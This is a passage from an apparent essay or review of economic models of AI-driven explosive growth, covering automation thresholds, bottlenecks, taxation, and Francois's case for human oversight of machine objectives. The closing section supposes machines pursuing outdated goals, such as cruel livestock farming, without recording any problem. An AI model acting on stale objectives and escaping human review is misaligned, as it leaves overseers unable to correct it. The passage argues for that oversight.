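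*Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, an online essay on these rival theories, attributes most of the long fall in research productivity to ideas getting harder to find, as Jones does. But it gives some weight to the other explanation because many growth theorists accept it, and argues that "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" did not settle the dispute. Trammell and Korinek explain that the dispute is hard to settle because data on research effort cannot distinguish harder problems from crowding among researchers.

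### Example 4: superintelligence comes first

In the first three examples, growth explodes because machines replace people. The fourth follows Good's story, in which an intelligence explosion comes first. The chapter represents this by dividing tasks into cognitive and physical ones, each with its own level of productivity. The AI works on its own intelligence, so

yearly change in cognitive productivity = (cognitive productivity)^(1+ω).

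This is the simple equation from Example 2 with ω (omega) in place of φ. If ω is above zero, intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. If ω is 1 and intelligence starts out growing 1 percent a year, that date is 100 years away.

Whether output also becomes infinite depends on how easily cognitive tasks can substitute for physical ones. If the elasticity of substitution between them is one or more, output explodes along with intelligence, but if it is below one, physical tasks limit output. Aghion and colleagues considered it uncontroversial that physical tasks are essential, so they expected the direct effect on output to be modest.

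A superintelligent AI might also work out how to make physical tasks more productive. The chapter describes this with a second equation:

yearly change in physical productivity = (cognitive productivity)^c × F(K, L),

where *c* is a positive number. (The chapter uses another letter.) Aghion and colleagues wrote that physical productivity would then clearly explode along with intelligence, and output with it.

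That conclusion needs a stronger assumption, because physical productivity and intelligence explode together only if *c* is at least as large as ω. If *c* is smaller, the pace of physical improvement still becomes infinite at the same date as intelligence, but it rises so late that the level of physical productivity is finite at that date. Suppose capital and labor are constant, ω is 1, *c* is one half, and physical productivity initially improves by 1 percent a year. Intelligence becomes infinite after 100 years, by which time physical productivity has only tripled.

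The distinction has some practical meaning because it concerns how much physical progress the economy makes while the AI is extremely but not infinitely intelligent, which is the only part of the scenario that could happen. The chapter added that both equations were special cases and might well be wrong.

Whether ω is above zero is an empirical question about AI research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined it in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published in 2025 by Forethought, a research organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of people working on it had grown, and found that software had probably improved faster. If so, a given percentage improvement in software requires a smaller percentage increase in research effort, and an AI that did all the research could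 keep accelerating its own progress.

Trammell and Korinek report that the computation needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown somewhat more slowly than that progress. They warn that the comparison leaves out other inputs and discoveries borrowed from other fields. Computing power for experiments is probably one of those inputs. If it contributed much of the progress, researchers contributed less, and the case for a positive ω is weaker.

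### Production compared with research

In their 2026 review in the *Annual Review of Economics*, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production has a more reliable effect on growth than automating research, although most public discussion of an intelligence explosion concerns research. Once machines can replace people throughout production, growth rises dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, even if nobody automates research. Automating research alone might do much less, or it might produce a more extreme explosion than automating production alone could.

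The threshold in Example 3 shows the difference. For growth to explode, machines must perform more than the share of research tasks given in the following table.

| Machines' share in making goods | Whole economy (1−φ = 3) | φ of zero (1−φ = 1) | Computer chips (1−φ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Impossible | 67% | 13% |
| 50% | Impossible | 50% | 10% |
| 70% | 90% | 30% | 6% |
| 80% | 60% | 20% | 4% |
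| 95% | 15% | 5% | 1% |

With the estimate for the whole economy, even fully automated research does not make growth explode unless machines do more than two thirds of the work in making goods. Above that level, the share of research that must be automated falls quickly. The bottom row is relevant because land and other natural resources earn a little under 5 percent of income, so machines might account for only about 95 percent of production even if they replaced every worker. Trammell and Korinek argue that this would not prevent an explosion as long as machines also did a meaningful part of the research.

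If machines do all the research, people continue to make the goods, and the population grows 1 percent a year, the same estimates give a small permanent gain in the growth of technology, from about 0.33 to 0.5 percent. The temporary gain could be much larger. Trammell and Korinek calculated that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing power of those chips had been doubling about every ten months.

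A burst of research on this scale could also lead to machines that automate production. In practice, automated research might therefore bring about the conditions for an explosion that it could not sustain alone. Trammell and Korinek mention three more reasons why it could turn out stronger than the estimates imply:

- A larger AI system may make better use of extra resources than a larger crowd of separate researchers, who can exchange ideas only slowly.
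- A laboratory can run many copies of its best AI researcher, whereas the average ability of human researchers has probably fallen as the profession has grown. Correcting for that decline lowers 1−φ from about 3 to 1.7 if research effort has constant returns.
- Progress in chips and software has been much cheaper in research effort than progress in the economy as a whole.

However, useful discoveries may depend on information that only real economic activity generates. Even ten million brilliant virtual researchers would then have to wait for factories, hospitals and customers to supply it.

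The review also gives a reason to expect full automation of production eventually, even without a breakthrough in AI. Suppose a robot that can do any job already exists but costs ten times as much as the worker it would replace. If wages rise 2 percent a year and the robot's price doesn't change, the robot becomes cheaper than the worker after about 115 years. From then on, firms can add robots wherever they would have hired people, and growth behaves as in Example 1. Better AI would bring that date forward by making the robot cheaper or more capable.

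Labor's share of income falls toward zero in most of these scenarios. Wages can still rise quickly if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, as they do in Nordhaus's simulation. If machines are perfect substitutes, wages stagnate unless technology also makes people more productive.

Wages can even fall, because as robots improve, firms may put their capital into robots and stop buying equipment for human workers. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, if equipment has a weight of one third in production with human workers, wages rise only if technology improves people's productivity more than half as fast as it improves the robots. Explosive growth could therefore leave workers much richer than today, or poorer.

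### The conditions in work from 2026

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the threshold by replacing the single stock of ideas with a network of research fields. The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, discoveries in one field speed up research in others. Better chips, for example, let AI researchers run more experiments, and better AI helps to design chips. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

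They also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. If machines do all the research on software and just 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. That is far less automation than the 75 percent threshold in Example 3. Much of the gap probably arises because the 75 percent figure uses an estimate of φ for the whole economy, whereas the simulation begins with AI software and hardware, where the same amount of research has produced far more progress. The right-hand column of the table above shows how low the threshold falls in such fields. The six-year figure therefore depends on those fields continuing to make as much progress per unit of research as they have so far, even as their output grows enormously.

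Firms also automate both goods production and research in Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 model, which is based on their estimates of American automation since 1950. Growth accelerates in this model too, but very slowly, because the tasks that people still do limit total output.

Davidson and colleagues also allowed for such weak links and found that they do not prevent a growth explosion if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. At the historical pace that Jones and Tonetti estimated, people would still be doing half of their current tasks in about 40 years.

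## Bottlenecks that could prevent an explosion

After their four examples of explosive growth, Aghion, Jones and Jones gave four reasons why such growth might never happen. People may remain essential for some tasks. New ideas may become too hard to find, even for an AI. It may be impossible to do some tasks much better than we do now. And if new inventions replace old ones almost at once, people may lose the incentive to do their part of the research.

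### Automation limits

The first objection is that machines will never do every task. When the elasticity of substitution is below one, growth can explode only if they do. Growth could still be faster than today while automation continued. The chapter takes no side on whether AI will eventually do all essential cognitive work, which it describes as widely debated.

People might keep doing some work even if machines could do it well. In an essay on Baumol's cost disease, Coey (2025) noted that if customers want a performance by a person, then by definition no technology can supply a perfect substitute. No one knows how much of the economy will consist of such work.

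A permanent human bottleneck can still allow enormous growth. If ρ is −1 and machines are unlimited, halving the share of tasks that people do quadruples the maximum output, because each remaining task gets twice as many workers and only half as many tasks limit production. If that share fell from 20 percent to 1 percent, the maximum would rise 400-fold, enough for nearly 23 years of growth at 30 percent a year. Output would still be finite, but people living through those years would hardly notice the limit. Growth this fast would require machines to take over the other 19 percent of tasks quickly.

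### Search limits

The second objection is that ideas may get too hard to find. Example 2, in which machines do all the research, leads to an explosion only if φ is above zero, and an AI can improve itself ever faster only if φ is above zero for research on AI.

There are two main explanations for why ideas get harder to find. One, which Samuel Kortum modeled in 1997, is *fishing out*: researchers make the easy discoveries first. AI would still face this problem. Aghion and colleagues compared AI to better fishermen and added that "it would not change what is in the pond". The other explanation is the *burden of knowledge*, which Benjamin Jones described in 2009. As knowledge accumulates, one person can master a shrinking share of it, so researchers have to specialize more narrowly. An AI that could absorb far more knowledge than a person might escape this burden.

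The estimate of about −2 for φ in the American economy is based on human researchers, so it combines the two effects. If they simply add up, removing the burden of knowledge would raise φ above zero only if that burden accounted for more than two thirds of the measured difficulty. The chapter doesn't separate the two effects in the estimate. It does speculate that ideas might become easier to find because machines would take over imitation and learning, freeing human researchers to look for entirely new kinds of products.

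But once machines also make the goods, φ no longer determines whether growth explodes. Preventing an explosion then takes a stronger assumption, that the supply of new ideas is finite and will eventually run out. Technology would then stop improving, and a fully automated economy would grow at a constant rate by adding machines.

### Baumol tasks and natural laws

In the chapter's first three examples, a single number, A, measures the productivity of every task, so a new idea improves them all equally. The third objection instead gives each task its own productivity. Even a superintelligent AI might then raise productivity without limit in some tasks and hardly at all in others.

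When ρ is −1, output is one divided by the average of the reciprocals of the tasks' contributions. If every task initially contributes 1, output is 1. Suppose an AI then makes half of the tasks infinitely productive, while all workers and machines stay on their current tasks. The reciprocals for those tasks fall to zero and the others remain at one, so the average is one half and output is 2. If the AI makes 90 percent of tasks infinitely productive, the average is one tenth and output is 10.

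The economy can do better if it moves the workers and machines that it no longer needs to the tasks that are still scarce:

| Share of tasks with infinite productivity | Output, inputs left in place | Output, inputs moved to the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

Either way output is finite, and it can rise further only if the remaining tasks improve.

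As an example, the chapter compares computers with power plants. Colossus, a British codebreaking machine from 1943, could do about 500,000 operations a second, and the fastest supercomputer of 2016 could do about 180 billion times as many. Power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and Carnot's theorem in thermodynamics limits how much of their heat they can turn into work. A plant that turns 40 percent of its heat into electricity would be only 2.5 times as efficient if it wasted nothing, and Carnot's limit is lower than that. Aghion and colleagues saw the history of computing as a possible warning, since computers had become far faster while economic growth had not accelerated and might even have slowed.

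Natural laws could also prevent an explosion in output in the fourth example, in which a superintelligent AI works out how to improve physical tasks. If physical productivity has a fixed maximum, intelligence can explode without output exploding too.

But an economy that cannot do a task more efficiently can still do more of it, provided machines do the work. The fully automated economy of Example 1 grows 2 percent a year without better technology. Suppose half of its tasks become infinitely productive and the rest never improve. If ρ is −1, moving all the machines to the difficult half raises output per unit of capital fourfold, from 0.35 to 1.4. With the same saving and depreciation rates, output then grows 23 percent a year without further inventions. Incomes would double about every three years, although this is neither a Type I nor a Type II explosion. The chapter briefly mentions this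 possibility and adds that growth would accelerate if the difficult tasks could improve even somewhat.

This reply doesn't work for inputs that nobody can make more of, such as land. If natural resources earn 5 percent of income and the elasticity of substitution between them and everything else is one half, a fixed supply limits output to 20 times its present level unless people learn to use resources more efficiently. Natural laws are therefore a more serious obstacle when they limit the total amount of an essential input than when they only limit how efficiently a machine can run.

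### Creative destruction

The fourth objection, from Aghion's own field, is that AI could weaken the incentive to do research. Companies pay for research because a successful invention earns monopoly profits until a better one replaces it. If AI makes replacements arrive sooner, companies have less time to earn those profits, and people may stop doing the research that machines cannot do.

The chapter's appendix models this with two steps for each innovation. The first produces a general technology that nobody can use profitably by itself. In the second, people do research to find a product that uses the technology, and whoever finds it gets a patent on the product. During this step, people choose between research and making goods, and some choose research only if its expected reward matches the wage. Once they find the product, everyone makes goods until the next general technology arrives.

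If μ (mu) is the rate at which general technologies arrive, n is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is how productive each of them is, then

average time between innovations = 1/μ + 1/(λn).

AI raises μ, which shortens the first wait. But the search for a replacement product also begins sooner, so patents are worth less and fewer people do research, which lengthens the second wait. Aghion and colleagues concluded that when the first wait falls to zero, human research does too, so the second wait becomes infinite and growth falls to zero.

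The appendix's own equations do not support such a strong conclusion. An inventor keeps the monopoly until somebody completes the human step for the next innovation. If hardly anyone did research, that would take a very long time, so a patent would be very valuable and people would have a strong incentive to return to research. As μ goes to infinity, the research equation becomes the same as in the ordinary creative destruction model at the start of the appendix, where people do research and the economy grows.

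In a numerical example, the interest rate is 5 percent, each innovation raises productivity by 20 percent, and output is proportional to the square root of the labor used to make goods. If the entire workforce did research, it would complete the human step in five years on average. As the wait for a new general technology falls from ten years to zero, the share of workers doing research during the human step falls from 75 to 43 percent, but growth rises from 1.1 to about 1.6 percent a year and levels off. In this model, AI discourages human research but growth continues, with another limit on how much automation can raise it.

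Rapid imitation may have discouraged research in practice too. The chapter cites Salomé Baslandze's finding that computers and the internet helped American firms take business from one another, and that productivity would have accelerated much more without this effect. Aghion and his coauthors suspected that AI could make copying so easy that inventors would prefer secrecy to patents.

They added two qualifications to the appendix model. First, only people can do the second step in the model. If AI could do it too, growth could explode as in the main examples. Second, AI speeds up the first step at no cost. If somebody had to pay for this, they would stop once people gave up on the second step, because the new technologies would be useless. AI would then never become fast enough to end growth. They added in a footnote that superintelligent AI might become so cheap that the collapse would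 happen anyway.

### How far intelligence alone can speed up research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) studied how much AI could accelerate a single laboratory or field. In his model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines, and its progress depends on many tasks with an elasticity of substitution below one. AI can help by doing more of the tasks or by getting better at those it already does.

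According to American and OECD figures, about two thirds of research spending goes to people and one third to everything else. Suppose ρ is −1 and machines become infinitely good at everything they already do. A laboratory no longer needs to spend money on those tasks, so it can hire 50 percent more researchers. Its progress speeds up by another 50 percent because the machines' tasks no longer slow the research. In total, progress becomes 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast.

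That is probably too generous, since the non-labor third also pays for buildings, materials, microscopes and particle accelerators, which a more intelligent computer can't replace. If AI accounts for only half of it, the gain shrinks to 1.44. The gains become large only when AI takes over work that people do now:

| Tasks at which machines become infinitely good | Speed of progress compared with now |
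|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 1.44 times |
| Everything machines do now | 2.25 times |
| The same, plus 25% of human tasks | 4 times |
| The same, plus 50% of human tasks | 9 times |
| The same, plus 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

Machines must take over slightly more than half of the human tasks to make progress ten times as fast, however intelligent they are. If they take over 60 percent, they also need to become about 100 times as productive, but at 80 percent a tenfold improvement is enough. Jones applied this to the prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI will soon amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If ρ is −1 and more than half of human research tasks require work outside a computer, even an unlimited number of such geniuses could not speed up progress tenfold.

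The share of such tasks varies widely between fields. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, contrasted software, which an AI can write and test thousands of times without physical testing, with drugs and computer chips, which require it. Benjamin Jones likewise expected very intelligent AI to accelerate pure mathematics far more than drug development or particle physics.

Faster research in a few fields would not be enough to transform the economy, because the economy depends on many fields. Jones called this a "double bottleneck": slow tasks hold back each field, and slow fields then hold back total output. He thought AI could matter without overcoming all of these bottlenecks. If it raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards would be about 50 times as high after 150 years.

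Jones's multiples describe only the initial jump in the speed of progress, because he held the research budget, wages and the price of machines fixed. In the explosion models, faster progress raises output, which pays for more research, and in his model doubling the budget doubles the speed of progress. A laboratory that initially speeds up fourfold could therefore speed up much more if its budget grew, although ideas might also get harder to find as it advanced. Jones defended the simplification because research is only about 3 percent of the economy, but he accepted that these wider effects would matter if AI overcame the bottlenecks.

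Bronwyn Hall (2025), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development"*, discussed the paper when it was presented at the conference. By Jones's account, Hall cited particle physics, in which computers transformed important tasks but people still do a large share of the work. If new tools keep creating new tasks for people, the share of research that machines do could stay well below 100 percent even as they take over old tasks.

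Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, wrote that bottlenecks were a recurring theme of the 2025 conference and tempered predictions of explosive growth. They listed physical experiments, regulatory approval and the time people take to adopt new technology. The last two differ from experiments because governments and companies can change their procedures but not how fast cells grow in a laboratory.

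### Charles Jones on weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) thought it quite possible that AI would accelerate growth, but expected weak links to delay most of the gains. Computers can invert matrices extremely quickly, he observed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Growth would accelerate greatly only if machines took over the vast majority of such tasks.

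The idea is also called the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals that failed in the cold and caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode in 1986. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used the accident to illustrate a theory of production in which one failure can ruin the value of everything else.

*Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) summarizes Jones's essay. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so with an elasticity of substitution of one half and other inputs unchanged, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent. In one of Jones's illustrations, AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent.

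Such figures are very sensitive to the elasticity of substitution. In the formula behind the table of infinitely productive tasks, unlimited output in half of all tasks raises total output by 19 percent if the elasticity is 0.2, doubles it if the elasticity is 0.5, and makes it unlimited if the elasticity is 1. These calculations also hold the rest of the economy fixed, whereas an AI that replaced all cognitive labor would presumably do a lot of research and help automate physical work.

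Jones's historical argument is harder to dismiss. American growth has stayed at about 2 percent a year through the spread of electricity, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Several of these technologies also automated parts of research, yet apparently none changed the long-run growth rate. Conversable Economist suggested that the economy may have needed all of them just to keep growing at 2 percent. However, none of them could do nearly all human tasks, so the record is consistent with a model in which growth explodes only after the last human tasks are automated.

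Charles Jones also warned that weak links could make AI more dangerous even while they delay its benefits. An economy has to improve nearly every link to benefit fully from AI, but an attacker only has to break one. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI makes the economy much richer.

### Evidence on substitution between tasks

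All of these arguments depend on ρ, and there is more evidence on it than there was in 2017. The most direct evidence for research comes from a 2019 study in which Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated ρ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, using differences in who worked on each project. By Jones's account, ρ appeared to be negative in every field, with a median estimate of about −1, equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of one half. The study shows that strong researchers cannot fully make up for weak ones on the same project. It did not test the effect of changing what machines can do, so applying the result to AI requires a further assumption.

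Jones proposed two informal tests for fields without such estimates. If a mistake in any one step ruins the whole project, the elasticity is one or less. If an important step has improved enormously without transforming the field, the elasticity is probably well below one. Economics meets the second condition. A computer can run a regression in a minute that would take a lifetime by hand, but economists do not understand the economy thousands of times better than they used to.

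He also cited Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much speeding up part of a program speeds up the whole. If half of a program's running time goes on steps that nobody can speed up, making the other half infinitely fast only doubles the program's speed. The arithmetic is the same when productivity becomes infinite in half of all tasks and the inputs stay in place, and it corresponds to a ρ of −1.

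Jones and Tonetti cited a 2025 study by Alwyn Young that estimated the economy-wide elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at 0.4 to 0.5. Nordhaus had put it close to one. Neither figure directly measures substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti explained that when wages rise relative to the cost of machines, firms also automate more tasks, so capital can replace labor more easily than one task can replace another. The elasticity between tasks may therefore be even lower than Young's estimate. The falling share of income paid to computers since the late 1990s also suggests an elasticity below one.

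The evidence is fairly consistent, but it comes from a period when people did most of the difficult work, and AI might change how easily one kind of work replaces another. The research group Epoch AI published a review of its own growth model in which the economist Ben Golub objected that the model treats ρ as fixed. At first AI might do routine tasks that make experienced workers more valuable, and later it might replace or supervise them. Golub warned that many of the model's predictions could change if ρ did. The objection applies equally to the chapter and to the later work by both Joneses.

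Inventors also have a strong incentive to find substitutes for whatever is scarce. Coey pointed out that recordings became a fairly good substitute for live music, Baumol's example, as Baumol acknowledged in 1967. But in the sixty years since, nobody has found a good substitute for most of Baumol's services with slow productivity growth, and their share of spending has risen.

### Bottlenecks as a delay

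Economists who emphasize weak links may still think an explosion is possible. In the January 2026 version of their model, Jones and Tonetti compared a future in which machines eventually do everything with one in which people keep a small set of tasks forever. Incomes become infinite in the first future, while in the second, growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people improve. The two paths look very similar for the next 75 years. In the main scenario, faster growth raises output by only 4 percent by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060.

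Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, used these results to explain why AI researchers and economists make such different forecasts. Coey thought they disagree mostly because economists consider weak links a serious constraint.

But the pace of automation matters as much as the elasticity. In March, Jones and Tonetti added a scenario in which AI makes the whole economy develop like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast. Tasks are still poor substitutes for one another there, yet incomes become infinite around 2060. If automation instead follows the pattern of American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075.

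Some critics think even the fast scenario is too slow. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), growth in that scenario reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, because machines will take over tasks sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. Both rates would be extraordinary by historical standards. An estimate of ρ cannot settle this disagreement about timing, because ρ determines how much the remaining human tasks hold back output, not how long people will keep doing them.

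### Whether growth is the right measure

Coey made a different criticism in an earlier essay, arguing that slow growth in total output can hide a transformed economy. Coey imagined an economy that makes only houses and computer code, where coding keeps getting more productive but building does not. If people want the two in fixed proportions, growth falls to zero, as in Baumol's economy.

If substitution is slightly easier, growth in total output can still fall to zero while the amount of code increases without limit. This happens because official statistics weight each product by its share of spending, and code becomes so cheap that its share is almost zero. Coey compared this with Nordhaus's work on lighting, where enormous improvements hardly appear in GDP. People in such an economy could be vastly better off even though measured growth had stopped.

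In the simplest versions of this economy, however, living standards can rise only so far. With fixed proportions, infinitely productive coding doubles them. With an elasticity of one half and equal initial spending, it quadruples them. Past GDP growth would measure these gains correctly, even after growth had stopped. Coey acknowledged in a footnote that GDP tracks living standards over the long run if people divide their spending the same way at every income level, and that poorly measured quality and new goods widen the gap between the two. The criticism is strongest where spending shares change with income or where quality and new goods are poorly measured.

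Health may be the most important such case. Conversable Economist raised the possibility that AI-based research could give people now alive several more decades of healthy life, and suggested that this might matter more to them than AI's effect on economic growth. A bottleneck that kept GDP growth near 2 percent would not necessarily prevent these health gains, although slow physical tests also limit medical research.

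## Patrick Francois on owning and directing the machines

Patrick Francois, who discussed the growth paper in Toronto, accepted its most extreme case and asked how people would live in it. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, Francois (2019) found compelling the computer scientists' view that machines might one day do every task better than people. Few scientists doubted that this would happen eventually, though it might take many generations. The chapter's reassuring result about the labor share would then fail, because it holds only while people do something better than machines. Francois called the analysis of singularities "fantastically interesting" and did not dispute it, but he focused on politics, which had not been a topic of the conference.

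### Who owns the machines

His argument about ownership has six steps:

1. Capitalist societies let successful inventors and investors keep large rewards because this encourages people to invent and invest.
2. At some point machines will do all the inventing, without human input.
3. From then on, rewarding people will not make technology improve any faster.
4. Society can therefore share the machines' income among everyone at no cost to growth.
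5. The countries likeliest to get there first are those that protect property best and tax success least.
6. Those countries may find sharing especially hard.

Earlier machines will have invented the newest ones, in a chain that leads back to machines people invented or paid for. The last generation of human inventors and investors could therefore claim everything that machines earn from then on. Francois thought the societies that coped best would be those most willing to override this claim. If everyone shared the income, he saw no remaining economic reason for some people to consume more than others. If the owners kept it, he expected massive unrest or a long autocracy. Soviet leaders ruled for decades after losing their people's cooperation, even without intelligent robots to help them.

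### Whether sharing would be free

Step 4 does not quite follow from step 3, because the owners' rewards affect saving as well as inventing. Someone still has to decide how much output to consume and how much to turn into new machines. In the fully automated economy of Example 1, a saving rate of 20 percent gives initial growth of 4 percent a year. If a tax on the machines' income led their owners to save only 15 percent, growth would start at 2.25 percent. Lower saving would reduce growth at every date, whereas today its long-run effect is only to lower the level of output.

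In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel agree with Francois that society would no longer need to reward hard work and enterprise, but they expect capital taxes to harm growth more than such taxes do now. They still favor them as almost the only way to limit inequality.

Nationalization, which Francois also mentioned, partly avoids this problem. A government that owned the machines could reinvest as much as private owners would have, if voters let it. It would also have to manage them well, and central planners have usually lacked the local knowledge that markets use. Agrawal and colleagues describe a 2025 paper in which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI could collect and process enough of this knowledge to make central decisions more efficient than markets. It would then matter a great deal who controls the AI, because public ownership would give whoever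 ran the government control of the whole economy.

Most of Francois's claim still holds if the tax falls only on rents. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, distinguish the normal return on capital, the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile, from rents, which are anything above that. A tax on rents does not reduce growth, while a tax on the normal return discourages saving. Francois called all of the machines' income "rents", which obscures this distinction.

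Korinek and Lockwood prefer a constant tax on consumption for an economy without labor. Suppose an owner has 100 to spend and can earn 10 percent by waiting a year. Without taxes, the owner can consume 100 now or 110 later. A consumption tax that doubles all prices reduces this to 50 now or 55 later, so waiting still earns 10 percent. A tax that takes half of capital income leaves 100 now or 105 later, so waiting earns only 5 percent. In their model, a very high consumption tax, returned to everyone in equal payments, brings people close to equal consumption without discouraging saving.

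Evasion and home production limit such a tax in practice. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gives an extreme example. A rich family converts its car factory to make robots, which do the housework and grow food and cotton on the family's land. The family buys and sells nothing, so the government has no transaction to tax.

A consumption tax also raises little if the owners, or the AI systems themselves, reinvest nearly everything. Korinek and Lockwood treat this as a harvesting problem, in which society decides how much of a growing stock of AI capital to take each year. In their simplest version, the best annual tax rate on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent, however productive the AI is. If people are less willing to shift consumption over time and AI capital yields a net 20 percent a year, the best rate is about 11 percent.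 Sharing does slow growth in this case, by an amount that depends on the tax rate.

### Investors who expect to share

Even a tax that does no economic harm after machines take over can reduce investment beforehand. A machine that earns 10 a year forever is worth 100 today to an investor who requires a 10 percent return. If the investor expects the government to take ownership of it after ten years, it is worth only 61, so the investor would no longer build it for 80. An AI project that earns most of its income in the distant future would lose even more of its value.

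Korinek and Lockwood exclude a one-time levy on existing capital from their tax system partly for this reason. A government can promise never to impose one, but it will be tempted to break the promise once the investments exist, and investors know this. Owners can also object that the levy is expropriation. An unexpected increase in the consumption tax has some of the same effect, because it reduces what existing wealth can buy.

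Francois blamed the leading countries' reluctance to share on their values. But those countries would also have attracted investment by letting investors expect to keep the proceeds. Sharing would then break a promise that had helped fund the machines, which is a harder problem than persuading people to be more generous.

Governments could reduce the conflict by buying shares in AI companies early. If a public fund buys 20 percent of a company at the market price, the sellers receive full payment and the public gets 20 percent of later profits. Those profits will be modest if AI disappoints and enormous if it transforms the economy. Korinek and Lockwood discuss such funds alongside *universal basic capital*, which would give everyone a stake in AI companies.

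Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, also favor universal basic capital, or a basic income funded by capital taxes. They add that people must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would concentrate again. They expect taxes on the use of AI software to work only for a while. In their model, AI software eventually becomes so abundant that nearly all income goes to the owners of scarce computers and robots, so the tax raises almost nothing.

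A country that raises its tax on capital when others don't also risks losing capital. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor earns 5 percent a year and puts all new investment in the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade. If the return is 100 percent, this takes a year at most. Francois's argument about sharing within a society also leaves out people in countries that own few machines. Carvalho expects those countries to lose income tax revenue as machines replace their workers, while the AI companies' profits go mostly to the United States, where other governments can hardly tax them.

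### Whether the owners would agree

Francois gave no evidence that the leading countries would be especially reluctant to share, and Carvalho is pessimistic for a different reason. Carvalho argues that elites in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries accepted democracy and the welfare state partly because they needed workers and feared strikes and revolts. Capable AI and robots would remove the need for workers, and AI surveillance would make revolts easier to suppress. Elites would then have no material reason to pay for a basic income, whatever their country's values had been.

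Carvalho presents this as a worst case rather than a forecast. It is still a serious problem for Francois, because he showed at most that owners could afford to share. In Carvalho's scenario, they could easily afford to share but would have no reason to.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts, partly because people consider inherited wealth less deserved than wages. They also doubt that ordinary people need economic importance to keep political power, since the ability to cause serious damage can also force others to listen. They compare broadly shared power to physical fitness, which people once got from work and now get at the gym. A society might likewise maintain a broad distribution of power on purpose after work stops providing it. They don't explain what institution would do this.

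One of Carvalho's proposals is to choose part of the legislature by lot, as ancient Athens chose many of its officials, so that a narrow elite could not easily capture it. Another is for competition authorities to consider who controls which companies, as well as market shares. Someone who owns 51 percent of a company, which owns 51 percent of other companies, which own 51 percent of still others, can control $300 billion worth of business with a claim to only 30 percent of its profits. Such measures would have to come before the owners became too powerful to regulate.

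### Deciding what the machines should aim at

Francois also thought that people would still have important work to do, even if machines were better at everything. That argument has five steps:

1. Machines will run and redesign the economy in pursuit of objectives that people gave them at some earlier date.
2. People's knowledge and values change, so those objectives can become outdated.
3. No permanent, well-defined social objective exists that people could give the machines instead.
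4. Machines cannot revise the objectives for us, because they would judge any revision by the old ones.
5. People must therefore keep checking what the machines are doing, discussing what they should do, and redirecting them.

He thought some machines need less supervision than this. A machine that diagnoses cancer, for example, has a simple objective, and doctors can easily tell whether it succeeds. The difficulty arises with a network of machines that keep inventing new machines in ways that no person fully understands.

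His main example begins in 2035, when people tell the machines to maximize human welfare in a utilitarian sense. The machines give animals no weight except where their treatment affects people. By 2050, people have learned more about animal brains, or have become richer and changed their minds, and they want to value other mammals as much as themselves. (Alternatively, they may have come to value the machines for their own sake.) Meanwhile, the machines may have invented a cheaper way to raise livestock that improves food but makes the animals miserable. This is a success by the 2035 standard, and the machines need not record any problem.

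Somebody has to find out what the machines have been doing, work out which parts matter, and explain them to citizens with little technical training. The citizens then have to decide what they want, and somebody has to change the machines' objectives. Francois accepted that reviewing the machines' behavior might reveal nothing wrong, but people would have to do the review to find out.

An obvious reply is to tell the machines in 2035 to follow whatever values people hold at any given time. They would then start protecting animals as soon as people wanted them to, without anyone rewriting their objectives. Francois would have to answer with step 3, for which he cited Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem.

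Arrow studied rules that combine individual rankings of at least three options into a consistent ranking for the group. He proved that no rule can do this for every possible set of rankings while meeting three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

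Majority voting shows what can go wrong. Suppose three citizens rank human comfort, animal welfare and faster growth as possible aims for the machines:

| Citizen | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Comfort | Animals | Growth |
| B | Animals | Growth | Comfort |
| C | Growth | Comfort | Animals |

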